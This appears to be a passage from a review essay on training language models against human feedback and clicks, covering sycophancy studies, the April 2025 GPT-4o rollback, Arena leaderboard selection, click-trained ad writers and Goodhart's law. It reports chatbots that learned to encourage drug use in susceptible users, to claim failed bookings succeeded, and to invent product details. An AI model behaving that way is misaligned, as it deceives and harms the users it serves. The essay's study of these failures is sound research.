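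In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training, which gave nine comparisons. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there once the models had learned to follow instructions from written examples. On a benchmark of personal advice, for instance, the score of the model SmolLM3 rose from 41.2% to 76.6% at that stage, then fell slightly to 74.2% after preference training.

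This is good evidence that preference pairs aren't solely to blame, but it doesn't rule out the raters' influence. Developers often take their written examples from existing models, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. If raters had already shaped those models, a new model could learn the raters' taste by imitating the examples, before it was trained on any preference pairs. Yang and colleagues also studied models of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained on fixed pairs, which differs from training on thumbs-up ratings from a product's own users.

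Replacing human raters with LLM judges doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into rubrics, then used the rubrics to train versions of a small Llama model. After 1,000 steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

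Current models still adjust their answers to suit the user. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changes the answer in 4–11% of cases. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. The two results can't be compared to measure progress, because Sharma and colleagues also told the model that its answer seemed wrong, and their 98% counts admissions of error rather than changed answers.

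### Treating susceptible users differently

A policy usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its output, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many raters share. When the user is also the judge, the conversation itself contains clues about what will please her. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a policy does with such clues. (This is the same Carroll who later advised on the critique of Wen and colleagues.)

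One study trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users played by a language model. Training used only the clearly good and clearly bad ratings, much as a company might use thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In some conversations, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. In others, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user who couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage the habits and to claim that failed bookings had gone through.

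Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mixed population. Users whose descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful replies, while those whose descriptions implied they made their own decisions rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them.

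Sufficiently thorough training on such feedback would push a model towards this behaviour, because no other behaviour earns the highest reward from both groups. The behaviour is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 with susceptible users, and the policy would behave well in the other 980. At that rate, the trained policy scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

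The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the safety scores but did little to reduce the harm. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from lying about the ticket, but the policy then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

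The users were simulated, and the experimenters designed the susceptible ones to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small group of users, but it doesn't measure how many real users are susceptible. The same thing could happen with requests that seem harmless, such as a request for comments on a manuscript. A model could learn to praise writers who seem to want praise and give honest feedback to the rest, and its average rating would look excellent.

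### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a version of this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

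OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames the model's sycophancy on too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer account of 2 May explains how the reward changed. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

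This can happen even when no signal is faulty. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user shares a weak poem. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply comes out ahead once thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the reward.

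Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automatic tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of people using the old version. These users seemed to like the new model.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length before release, informally called "vibe checks". Some testers said this model's behaviour felt slightly off and raised concerns about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because the numbers were positive and users had liked it.

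By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since called the release the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

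Both accounts come from the company responsible, and neither gives any measurements. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs signal probably contributed, but this is not proven. It is clearer why testing failed. The user tests recorded only reactions, and collecting more would not have helped. The testers came closer to a considered judgement because they spent longer with the model and knew how it was supposed to behave, even though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

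### How votes become a ranking

Developers also compete for human approval in public. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a famous name can't influence it. The site then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes to give each model, rather than each output, a score. On its scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

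Anonymity doesn't stop visitors from preferring longer replies or ones with more lists and bold type, which reward models also learn to favour. The site's answer is *style control*, which adds a term for style to the formula:

ln(odds that A beats B) = s_A − s_B + γ · (style of A − style of B)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, and the style term covers length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The same model's replies vary in length and layout between requests, so the site can estimate both the strengths and γ, the effect of style on votes.

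Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B. The log-odds are ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which puts A about 70 points ahead. If A's replies are usually longer and, judging by all the votes, the extra length adds 0.30 to the log-odds, only 0.11 is left to reflect A's strength, and its lead shrinks to about 18 points.

The adjustment corrects only for the features it measures, which don't include flattery, jokes or an air of confidence. It can also take away credit that a model deserves, since a reply may be longer because it is more complete, and a story may need its length. The adjustment changes only the published ranking, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still trains on the voters' preference for long replies.

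### Testing many versions

Developers can also improve their ranking by choosing which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of companies could test several unreleased versions on the Arena and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the version with the highest score can raise a model's score even if every version is equally good. Suppose Meta's 27 versions all have a true score of 1,300, but each has so few votes that its measured score is typically off by about 10 points (the standard error). The highest of the 27 measured scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, or about 1,320. The winner would beat a model with a true score of 1,300 half the time, not the 53% implied by a 20-point lead. Twenty points can move a model up several places where many models have similar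 scores. If the site discarded the old votes and tested the winner again, the extra points would disappear.

In practice the versions probably weren't all equal, so fresh votes wouldn't remove the whole advantage of choosing among them. Some might be chattier or more flattering than others, and a developer who picks the highest-scoring version picks the one that suits voters best. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of single outputs, with the public as the reward model. The resulting score can accurately measure what Arena visitors like at first sight.

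The best-known case is Meta's announcement of Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta cited a score near the top of the Arena for an experimental chat version of its Maverick model, which wrote long, chatty replies with many emojis. The version that people could download was different, and it ranked far lower when the Arena's operators added it. The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. They also published a sample of the votes and changed their rules.

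Access to data is another advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. In its experiments, training on even limited extra Arena data improved results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from very similar requests, by up to 112% in relative terms. The paper attributes these gains to fitting the Arena rather than to general improvement.

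The operators disputed parts of the analysis and rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that any developer could submit more models for testing. If every company tested 27 versions, they would be treated equally, but all their scores would be too high. Companies with the money to build that many versions would also still benefit most.

### When nothing can prove the raters wrong

In most of these studies, the researchers could identify raters' mistakes by comparing the ratings with something else. Wen and colleagues knew which programs worked, Sharma and colleagues knew which beliefs were false, and the simulated traveller would have found out at the airport that they had no ticket. Short stories offer no such check. The last column of Wen's table shows how often raters accept bad work, so nobody could fill it in for fiction without first deciding which stories are bad.

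The closest evidence is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data on claims about the user's own actions or work that nobody can verify. This category would include a claim that a poem captures how its author felt. For these claims, Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured the more agreeable reply by 8.6 percentage points and Arena voters by 7.9, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

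Cheating is also harder to define in fiction. An invented statistic in an argument is a fault whether or not the reader notices it, but a story is invented and is supposed to work on the reader's feelings. Suppose a policy learns that raters vote for stories with a dying grandmother on the first page. A rater who cries may have had exactly the experience she wanted, or may feel a week later that the story moved her with an easy trick, but her vote is the same in both cases. An editor might call the grandmother a trick too, while the policy's developer could answer that readers liked her, and no hidden answer, like the tests for Wen's programs, would settle the disagreement.

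## What has copywriting shown about training on clicks?

A good advertisement may be as hard to define as a good story, but advertisers can count clicks, which makes advertising the best-measured case of training on human reactions. LitBench kept stories with as few as ten votes, whereas thousands of people may see one version of an advertisement, and each either clicks or doesn't. A company that has trained a policy on past clicks can also publish the policy's new text and count again, so it can directly measure the gap between predicted and actual reactions.

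### What a click leaves out

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop advertises online and can't choose between two lines. She runs a *split test*, which shows each line to a random part of the same audience, so that any difference beyond chance must come from the wording. These results are invented:

| Line | Views | Clicks | Repairs booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good bikes, honestly mended | 10,000 | 300 | 15 |
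| Are your brakes about to fail? | 10,000 | 400 | 12 |

The second line has the higher click-through rate, 4% against 3%, but it does worse on *conversions*, the actions the advertiser ultimately wants, which here are bookings. The difference of three bookings could easily be luck, though. A count of 15 typically varies by about 4 through chance, or a quarter, while a count of 300 varies by only about 17, or 6%. Conversions are closer to what the owner wants, but clicks give a clearer signal, so many systems train on clicks.

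Both counts also leave out what happens afterwards. A booking counts the same whether the customer comes back every year or complains and asks for a refund. People who felt tricked by the line about brakes may ignore the shop's next advertisement, and the table doesn't record that loss of trust. The counts also don't measure whether the advertisement helped the reader. If someone with good brakes clicked in alarm, the advertisement only worried her, but the split test counts her as a success.

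### Meta's AdLlama

Advertisers on Facebook can have a language model suggest variations of their text. They can use, edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best. The first models behind this tool imitated rewritten advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks.

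The training data came from advertisers who had already tried several human-written texts for the same advertisement, with the same image, title and targeting. The researchers kept English texts with at least 2,000 views and paired them, marking the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. This produced about 7 million pairs, while LitBench's training set has fewer than 44,000. Meta's system shifts views towards whichever text is doing well, and the two texts may have reached different people, so the comparisons are not quite split tests.

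A reward model fitted to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula picked the text with the higher click-through rate in about 57% of new pairs. Jiang and colleagues also tried a model that predicted the click-through rate itself, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 against the reward model, with penalties for length and for moving away from the starting model. The score rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Although the reward was based on 7 million pairs of real reactions, the researchers chose which version of the model to keep by using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human comparisons.

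The live trial ran for ten weeks from February 2024 and covered 34,849 US advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad versions. Meta gave AdLlama to a random half of the advertisers and the best imitation model to the rest. After adjusting for each advertiser's past click-through rate and other characteristics, Jiang and colleagues estimate that AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%.

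The size of the effect is quite uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 13%, and the p-value is 0.03. Dividing each group's clicks by its views gives 3.44% for AdLlama and 3.04% for the imitation model, a relative difference of 13%. The adjusted figure is safer but only half as large, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

The trial also doesn't show that each of AdLlama's texts was 6.7% better. Advertisers who had AdLlama created 18.5% more versions, about 19.9 per advertiser instead of 16.8, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take the increase in versions as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But a delivery system that favours the best performers will usually find a better one among more versions, so part of the gain could come from having more versions. On the other hand,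 the click-through rates cover all the advertisers' new advertisements that sought a direct response, and any without AI text would dilute the texts' effect.

All the researchers were current or former Meta employees. The paper calls the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but the trial did not measure sales, returns, complaints or what Facebook's users thought of the advertisements. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that clicks are a proxy for conversions. Among the limitations, it mentions that high-performing advertisements may be less creative and that the reward ignores the variety of advertisements across the platform.

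### How can a 57% predictor raise an average?

An accuracy of 57% is close to guessing, partly because click data is noisy. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views. On average they receive 62 and 66 clicks, but the difference typically varies by about 11 clicks by chance. The better text therefore gets more clicks only about 64% of the time, and even a perfect reward model could not exceed that accuracy on such pairs. Many texts in Meta's data had more views, so the highest achievable accuracy for the whole set was probably higher.

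A weak predictor can also be useful because the policy can choose among many possible texts. If scores and click-through rates both follow bell curves, their correlation ρ is related to the accuracy on pairs by

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Choosing the text with the highest score out of n then improves the click-through rate, on average, by

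gain = ρ · σ · m(n)

where σ is the typical spread in click-through rates among texts for the same advertisement, and m(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. Suppose the spread is 10% of the average rate. The better-scoring of two texts, where m is 0.56, gains only about 1.2%. The best-scoring of 16, where m is 1.77, gains nearly 4%. Training moves the policy towards texts that it would otherwise have written rarely, which has a similar effect to choosing from a larger group.

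Individual choices are still often wrong, so an advertiser with a single advertisement might well do worse with AdLlama. The benefit appears only across thousands of advertisements. The calculation also doesn't account for overoptimisation, which presumably produced Meta's irrelevant and repetitive outputs.

### Clicks at Alibaba, conversions at Baidu

Meta compared one model with another. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test at the Chinese company Alibaba, where a model had to write product titles that drew more clicks than the existing human-written ones. Titles from a simply prompted model had a click-through rate 9.83% below that of the human titles.

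The reward is based only on clicks. The researchers had a model write a million titles for 200,000 products and tested them for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic. Each title that beat the human-written one became the preferred title in a pair, and the researchers trained the policy on 500,000 such pairs using direct preference optimisation.

Many of those wins were luck. In an earlier experiment, training on pairs with at most 100 views gave an accuracy of 52.3%, while pairs with more than 500 views gave 57.6%. Chen and colleagues therefore ran an identical second test alongside the first and halved the weight of any pair whose order differed between the two tests. This filter is fairly weak, because two equally good titles have the same order in both tests about half the time by chance, so such pairs keep three quarters of their weight on average. The method also gives more weight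 to larger wins, which luck tends to produce when views are few.

The method nevertheless worked in a live test. The trained model's titles beat the human ones for 60.2% of products, and their overall click-through rate was 4.76% higher. Across the whole platform, clicks rose by 1.11% and advertising revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02%. Advertising revenue doesn't show whether buyers were pleased with what they bought.

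To keep the titles varied, Chen and colleagues retrieved five successful titles from similar products for each item and had the model imitate each one. This produced more diverse candidates than ordinary sampling. But they measured variety only in these candidates, before the click training. The reward also includes no check that a title is true.

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, uses more than clicks to reward a system that writes search advertisements. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, whose reward includes the predicted chance that someone who sees the text will both click and convert. Other rewards cover length, format, relevance, correctness and the risk of breaking advertising rules. To keep its outputs varied, the system also penalises phrases of two to ten words that recur too often across them, partly because people tire of repeated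 text. The penalty applies only to the repeated words, not the whole text.

Wang and colleagues report that their reinforcement learning model produced 9.19% more conversions per view in live traffic than an older production model. An imitation model had already achieved a 5.25% gain, so reinforcement learning added about 3.7% over imitation. The paper gives no sample size or margin of error for these figures. The share of texts that passed Baidu's automatic compliance screening rose from 73% with the older model to 94%.

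The most informative result is a comparison of versions trained with different rewards, which shows how they scored after 150 steps.

| Rewards in training | Predicted conversions (%) | Variety | Relevance, correctness and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128 | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| The above, plus conversions | 0.450 | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| The above, plus variety | 0.320 | 0.894 | 0.621 |
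| The above, plus relevance, correctness and compliance | 0.184 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The same rewards, with some penalties applied to single words | 0.203 | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions but made the text more repetitive and less relevant, correct or compliant. When the policy was also trained on the other rewards, it kept only about a quarter of that gain. Some of the loss may be due to slower learning, since the comparison stops at 150 steps. For the rest, either the conversion model overrated repetitive and exaggerated text that would not have sold anything, or such text may really sell more. Only in the second case would the quality rewards reduce Baidu's sales. Baidu's live results cover only the full system, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

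These safeguards are also proxies. *Interactor* (2026), a similar system for search advertisements, combines predicted clicks with a language model's check of whether the text matches the page it links to. These checks matched human annotations on more than 80% of 200 examples, so a policy could still exploit the remaining errors.

### Which words get clicked

Upworthy, a website that helped to pioneer click-bait, left the best public record of which headlines attract clicks. It showed visitors different headlines for the same story, so the choice of story can't explain differences in click rates within a test. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) analysed about 105,000 headline versions, with some 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

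The effect is small for any one headline. About 1.5% of views in those totals led to a click, so a negative word would bring roughly 35 more clicks per 100,000 views. But a policy in training can add negative words to every headline, and more than one to each. If the effect compounds, three extra negative words would raise clicks by 7%, about as much as Meta reported for AdLlama, without improving the story or making the headline more accurate.

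The tests randomised whole headlines, not single words, so a headline that Upworthy's editors made more negative may also have been more specific, which could explain part of the effect. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, another study based on thousands of headline experiments, cites earlier evidence that people generally prefer to use positive language, but also that bad events hold attention more strongly than good ones. The preference for bad news extends beyond Upworthy, and to sharing as well as clicks, as the title of *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* indicates. That paper also cites studies linking negative news to sadness, anger, stress and anxiety, which click-through rates don't measure.

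*PushGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes phone notifications for videos, found that naming a celebrity or giving a specific number often raised clicks substantially. That is harmless if the celebrity appears in the video, but the paper warns that reinforcement learning can amplify the preference for such details until the policy adds false ones. The team therefore trains the writing model by imitation and uses the reward model only to choose among its finished texts. They have put off reinforcement learning until they can add further checks.

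### Moloch's Bargain

If invented details attract customers, a model trained to compete for customers might learn to invent them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this in three simulated markets. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Both models had instructions to stay faithful to the source.

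The audience consisted of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini. Each character read two texts, wrote down some thoughts and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model then learned to imitate the winning texts. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the characters' thoughts. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for faults. These are the results for text feedback, where an untrained model would win 50% of the time against itself:

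| Model and task | Wins against the untrained model | Fault | Texts with the fault, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Figures not in the source | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.66% → 4.79% |
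| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.78% → 5.53% |

In one example, the product description for a watch case did not mention its material. The untrained model didn't either, but after training on text feedback, the model praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone". In another, a news article gave a death toll of at least 78, and the trained model's post raised it to 80.

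The paper's abstract makes the trade-off between better results and more deception look more regular than it was. It pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The abstract's figures for elections, 4.9% more votes and 22.3% more disinformation, come from different models. The simulated customers also had to buy one of two products, so a product could only gain sales by taking them from its rival. The experiment therefore can't show whether total sales would rise.

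The sales result is also fragile. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times. In two of the three checks, it found misrepresentation in 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training with text feedback, so the whole 14.0% rise comes from the other check. With Qwen, the simpler method raised misrepresentation by 57%, the largest relative rise in the sales task, but barely raised sales. This doesn't fit the "bargain" in the paper's title, which implies that the model gains something by giving up honesty.

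The strongest result is for Qwen's social media posts, where unsupported figures almost tripled and the three checks closely agreed. But in Llama's posts, unsupported figures decreased.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Misrepresentation in sales pitches again rose on average, this time by 18%. The rise for Llama with text feedback was clearer than before, from 2.44% of pitches to 3.58%. In campaign statements, populist language rose by 19%, but invented figures did not rise on average. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. El and Zou acknowledge that the effect depends on the audience.

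The characters, who include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, are another weakness. More importantly, they see only the two pitches and can't open the parcel to find that the case is not silicone, so the seller isn't penalized for inventing an advantage. Real customers can return a product and leave a bad review, but a reward based on clicks would ignore both.

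The checks by GPT-4o are hard to interpret too. For sales, El and Zou instructed it to judge whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would count as unfair or deceptive, not whether the pitch made a false claim. For posts and campaign statements, GPT-4o looked for figures that were absent from the source, but such figures may be true. Its verdicts on misrepresentation matched human ones on 18 of 20 examples, but 20 examples can't confirm a change of a fraction of a percentage point.

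The researchers also checked the gain in persuasiveness with people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products. Participants said the trained Llama's pitch would make them more likely to buy in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The reported p-value overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from the same few people and products. Still, the agreement suggests that the simulated customers predicted people's first reactions quite well. The participants did not buy anything, and they were asked only about the pitches' appeal, not their accuracy.

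No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment yet. The results support the modest claim that training a model on feedback from an audience that can't check facts sometimes makes it invent more of them. They don't show how much honesty generally falls as sales rise. PushGen's developers raised a similar concern after working with real clicks, which makes the claim more credible, though they don't report how often false content appeared.

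*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested the effect of instructing chat models to sell, rather than training them on customers' choices. The models recommended books, some of them sponsored. When told to persuade, they used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and attached caveats and warnings 55 points less often. They made things up only 3 points more often for sponsored books. Models told only to include the sponsored books described all the books in much the same way.

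Researchers have also begun field trials of whole sales conversations. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), for example, tests an agent trained on commercial conversations. Such an agent has more opportunity to mislead than a model that writes headlines, because it can adapt to what each customer reveals, much as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to do with susceptible users.

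### What advertising law leaves to the reward

El and Zou argue that the silicone claim could violate Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". They place the simpler training method's vaguer phrase, "high-quality materials", in a grey area because it can raise expectations without being demonstrably false.

A company can build such rules into the reward, as Baidu does with its penalty for risky claims. The model then learns to avoid whatever the checker detects, and the click or conversion reward shapes the rest of its writing. If vague praise sells nearly as well as a false claim and passes the check, training will favour vague praise. Model providers can also set limits, but these vary by subject. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task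 as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

The rule against deception also covers only some of the practices that training on clicks rewards. It would cover an invented material or a false price, but usually not a gloomy headline, a dull description of a rival's book or the same opening in a thousand advertisements. The bicycle shop's line "Are your brakes about to fail?" would win on clicks alone, and it would probably be lawful because it makes no explicit claim.

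## When does a predicted reaction stop tracking quality?

A policy trained on clicks would learn to write lines like "Are your brakes about to fail?", whether or not they did the shop or its customers any good. The worry behind this example applies to most training on taste, and it has three steps:

1. People's reactions to a work have causes other than its quality.
2. Training finds whichever cause is cheapest to produce.
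3. So strong training raises reactions without raising quality.

The first step is hard to deny, since length, layout, flattery and early votes all affect reactions. It fails only if quality is just the reaction, as some people would say of jokes. The second step fails when there is little optimisation, as when a developer picks the better of two drafts, or when no trick is easier than doing the work well. It does hold for length, because a policy can make text longer without adding information, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

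The third step doesn't follow from the other two. If quality is one of several causes of a reaction, training might raise quality along with the other causes, depending on how they vary.

### Choosing stories by the reaction they get

Suppose a story's reaction score R is the sum of its quality Q and an appeal term A, which covers everything else that moves the score, from a dying grandmother to the reward model's own mistakes. Suppose also that quality and appeal are independent, and that both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A story that scores 3 could owe its score to either, and because the two vary equally, the best guess is that it owes half to each. In general,

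expected quality = R · var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(A))

which here is R/2. Selecting stories for high reactions therefore gains half a unit of quality for each unit of reaction.

A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 16 stories gets an average reaction of about 2.5 and an average quality of about 1.25. Picking by quality directly would give an average quality of 1.77. Picking by reaction therefore loses some quality, but choosing from more stories always raises expected quality, which reaches 2.7 for the highest-scoring of 10,000. In this model, the first step of the argument is true but the conclusion is false.

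*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this mild form of Goodhart's law *regressional*. It arises whenever a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as height is with skill when basketball players are chosen by height alone. The *extremal* form is harder to anticipate, and occurs when optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range where the correlation held.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that in the mild form of Goodhart's law, as the required score rises, the correlation between score and quality among the works that pass falls towards zero, although their average quality keeps rising. A developer who compared scores with expert ratings only among the highest-scoring outputs might conclude that the reward had stopped working when it was still improving the stories.

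### Rare tricks

Extreme values are very rare on a bell curve. Suppose instead that one story in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 units of appeal, whatever the story's quality, and that everything else stays the same.

| Stories to choose from | Expected quality of the winner, no trick | Expected quality of the winner, with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
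| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The trick rarely appears among 10 stories but usually appears among 1,000, and a story that has it wins even if the story is otherwise ordinary. As the number of stories grows, quality rises and then falls, roughly as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve, even though the trick does no harm in itself and is as common in good stories as in bad ones.

When the appeal term is *heavy-tailed*, increasingly rare tricks can add increasingly large amounts of appeal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if appeal is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of the selected works returns to the average as the required score rises. If appeal has a light tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit.

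In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) describe an intermediate case in which quality is bounded and appeal has an exponential tail, so quality levels off as scores rise. They find that if appeal follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality's, higher scores go with lower quality among the top works. As a rough rule for thick tails, they suggest that selecting fewer than the top half can be counterproductive, even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9.

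Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open models, and they looked mostly light-tailed. If the errors were also light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should have kept rising in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, but it fell. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality.

Such dependence can mislead a developer even if the reward is right on average at every level of quality. In a case adapted from Majka and El-Mhamdi, readers judge very good and very bad stories exactly but make very large errors in both directions on middling ones. The highest scores then go to overrated middling stories, and stricter selection won't find the very good ones. The outcome is worse if the largest errors favour the worst work. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that in one such case, expected quality falls towards its minimum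 as the required score rises. With one choice of tail for the errors, doubling the required score cuts expected quality to about a quarter. A judge that, like those Heilig tested, prefers near-meaningless prose may be close to this case.

### When appeal is cheap or comes at the expense of quality

So far the developer has been choosing among finished stories. Training also changes what the policy writes, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is small for changes that the starting model often makes already. Suppose the starting model's stories have a standard deviation of 2 in appeal and 1 in quality. The variances are then 4 and 1, so the optimal policy gains only a fifth of a unit of quality per unit of reaction.

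Quality and appeal can also compete. The bicycle shop's window has room for about five words, and a word that alarms people can't also name a repair. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula allows for this:

quality gained per unit of reaction = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of appeal, and c is their covariance, which is negative when more appealing works tend to be lower in quality. The last column below shows the expected quality of the highest-scoring of 16 works.

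| Case | a | b | c | Quality per unit of reaction | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Appeal is cheap | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Appeal competes with quality | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Appeal is cheap and competes | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.62 |

If appeal competes with quality but is no easier to produce, the gain in quality per unit of reaction stays at a half. But there is less to select, because works lose in quality most of what they gain in appeal, so the reactions they get differ less. If appeal is easier to produce but doesn't compete with quality, selection still improves quality, but more slowly. Selection lowers quality only when both conditions hold and the negative covariance between appeal and quality is larger in magnitude than the variance of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result for goals that vary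 more than the error, which rules out the last row.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which resources are limited and the reward leaves out some of what a person values. It identifies the conditions under which optimising that reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. A five-word slogan fits this model better than a novel does, since an exciting first page needn't make a novel's ending worse. The invented silicone in "Moloch's Bargain" is an even clearer case, because adding it took a few words and made the pitch untrue.

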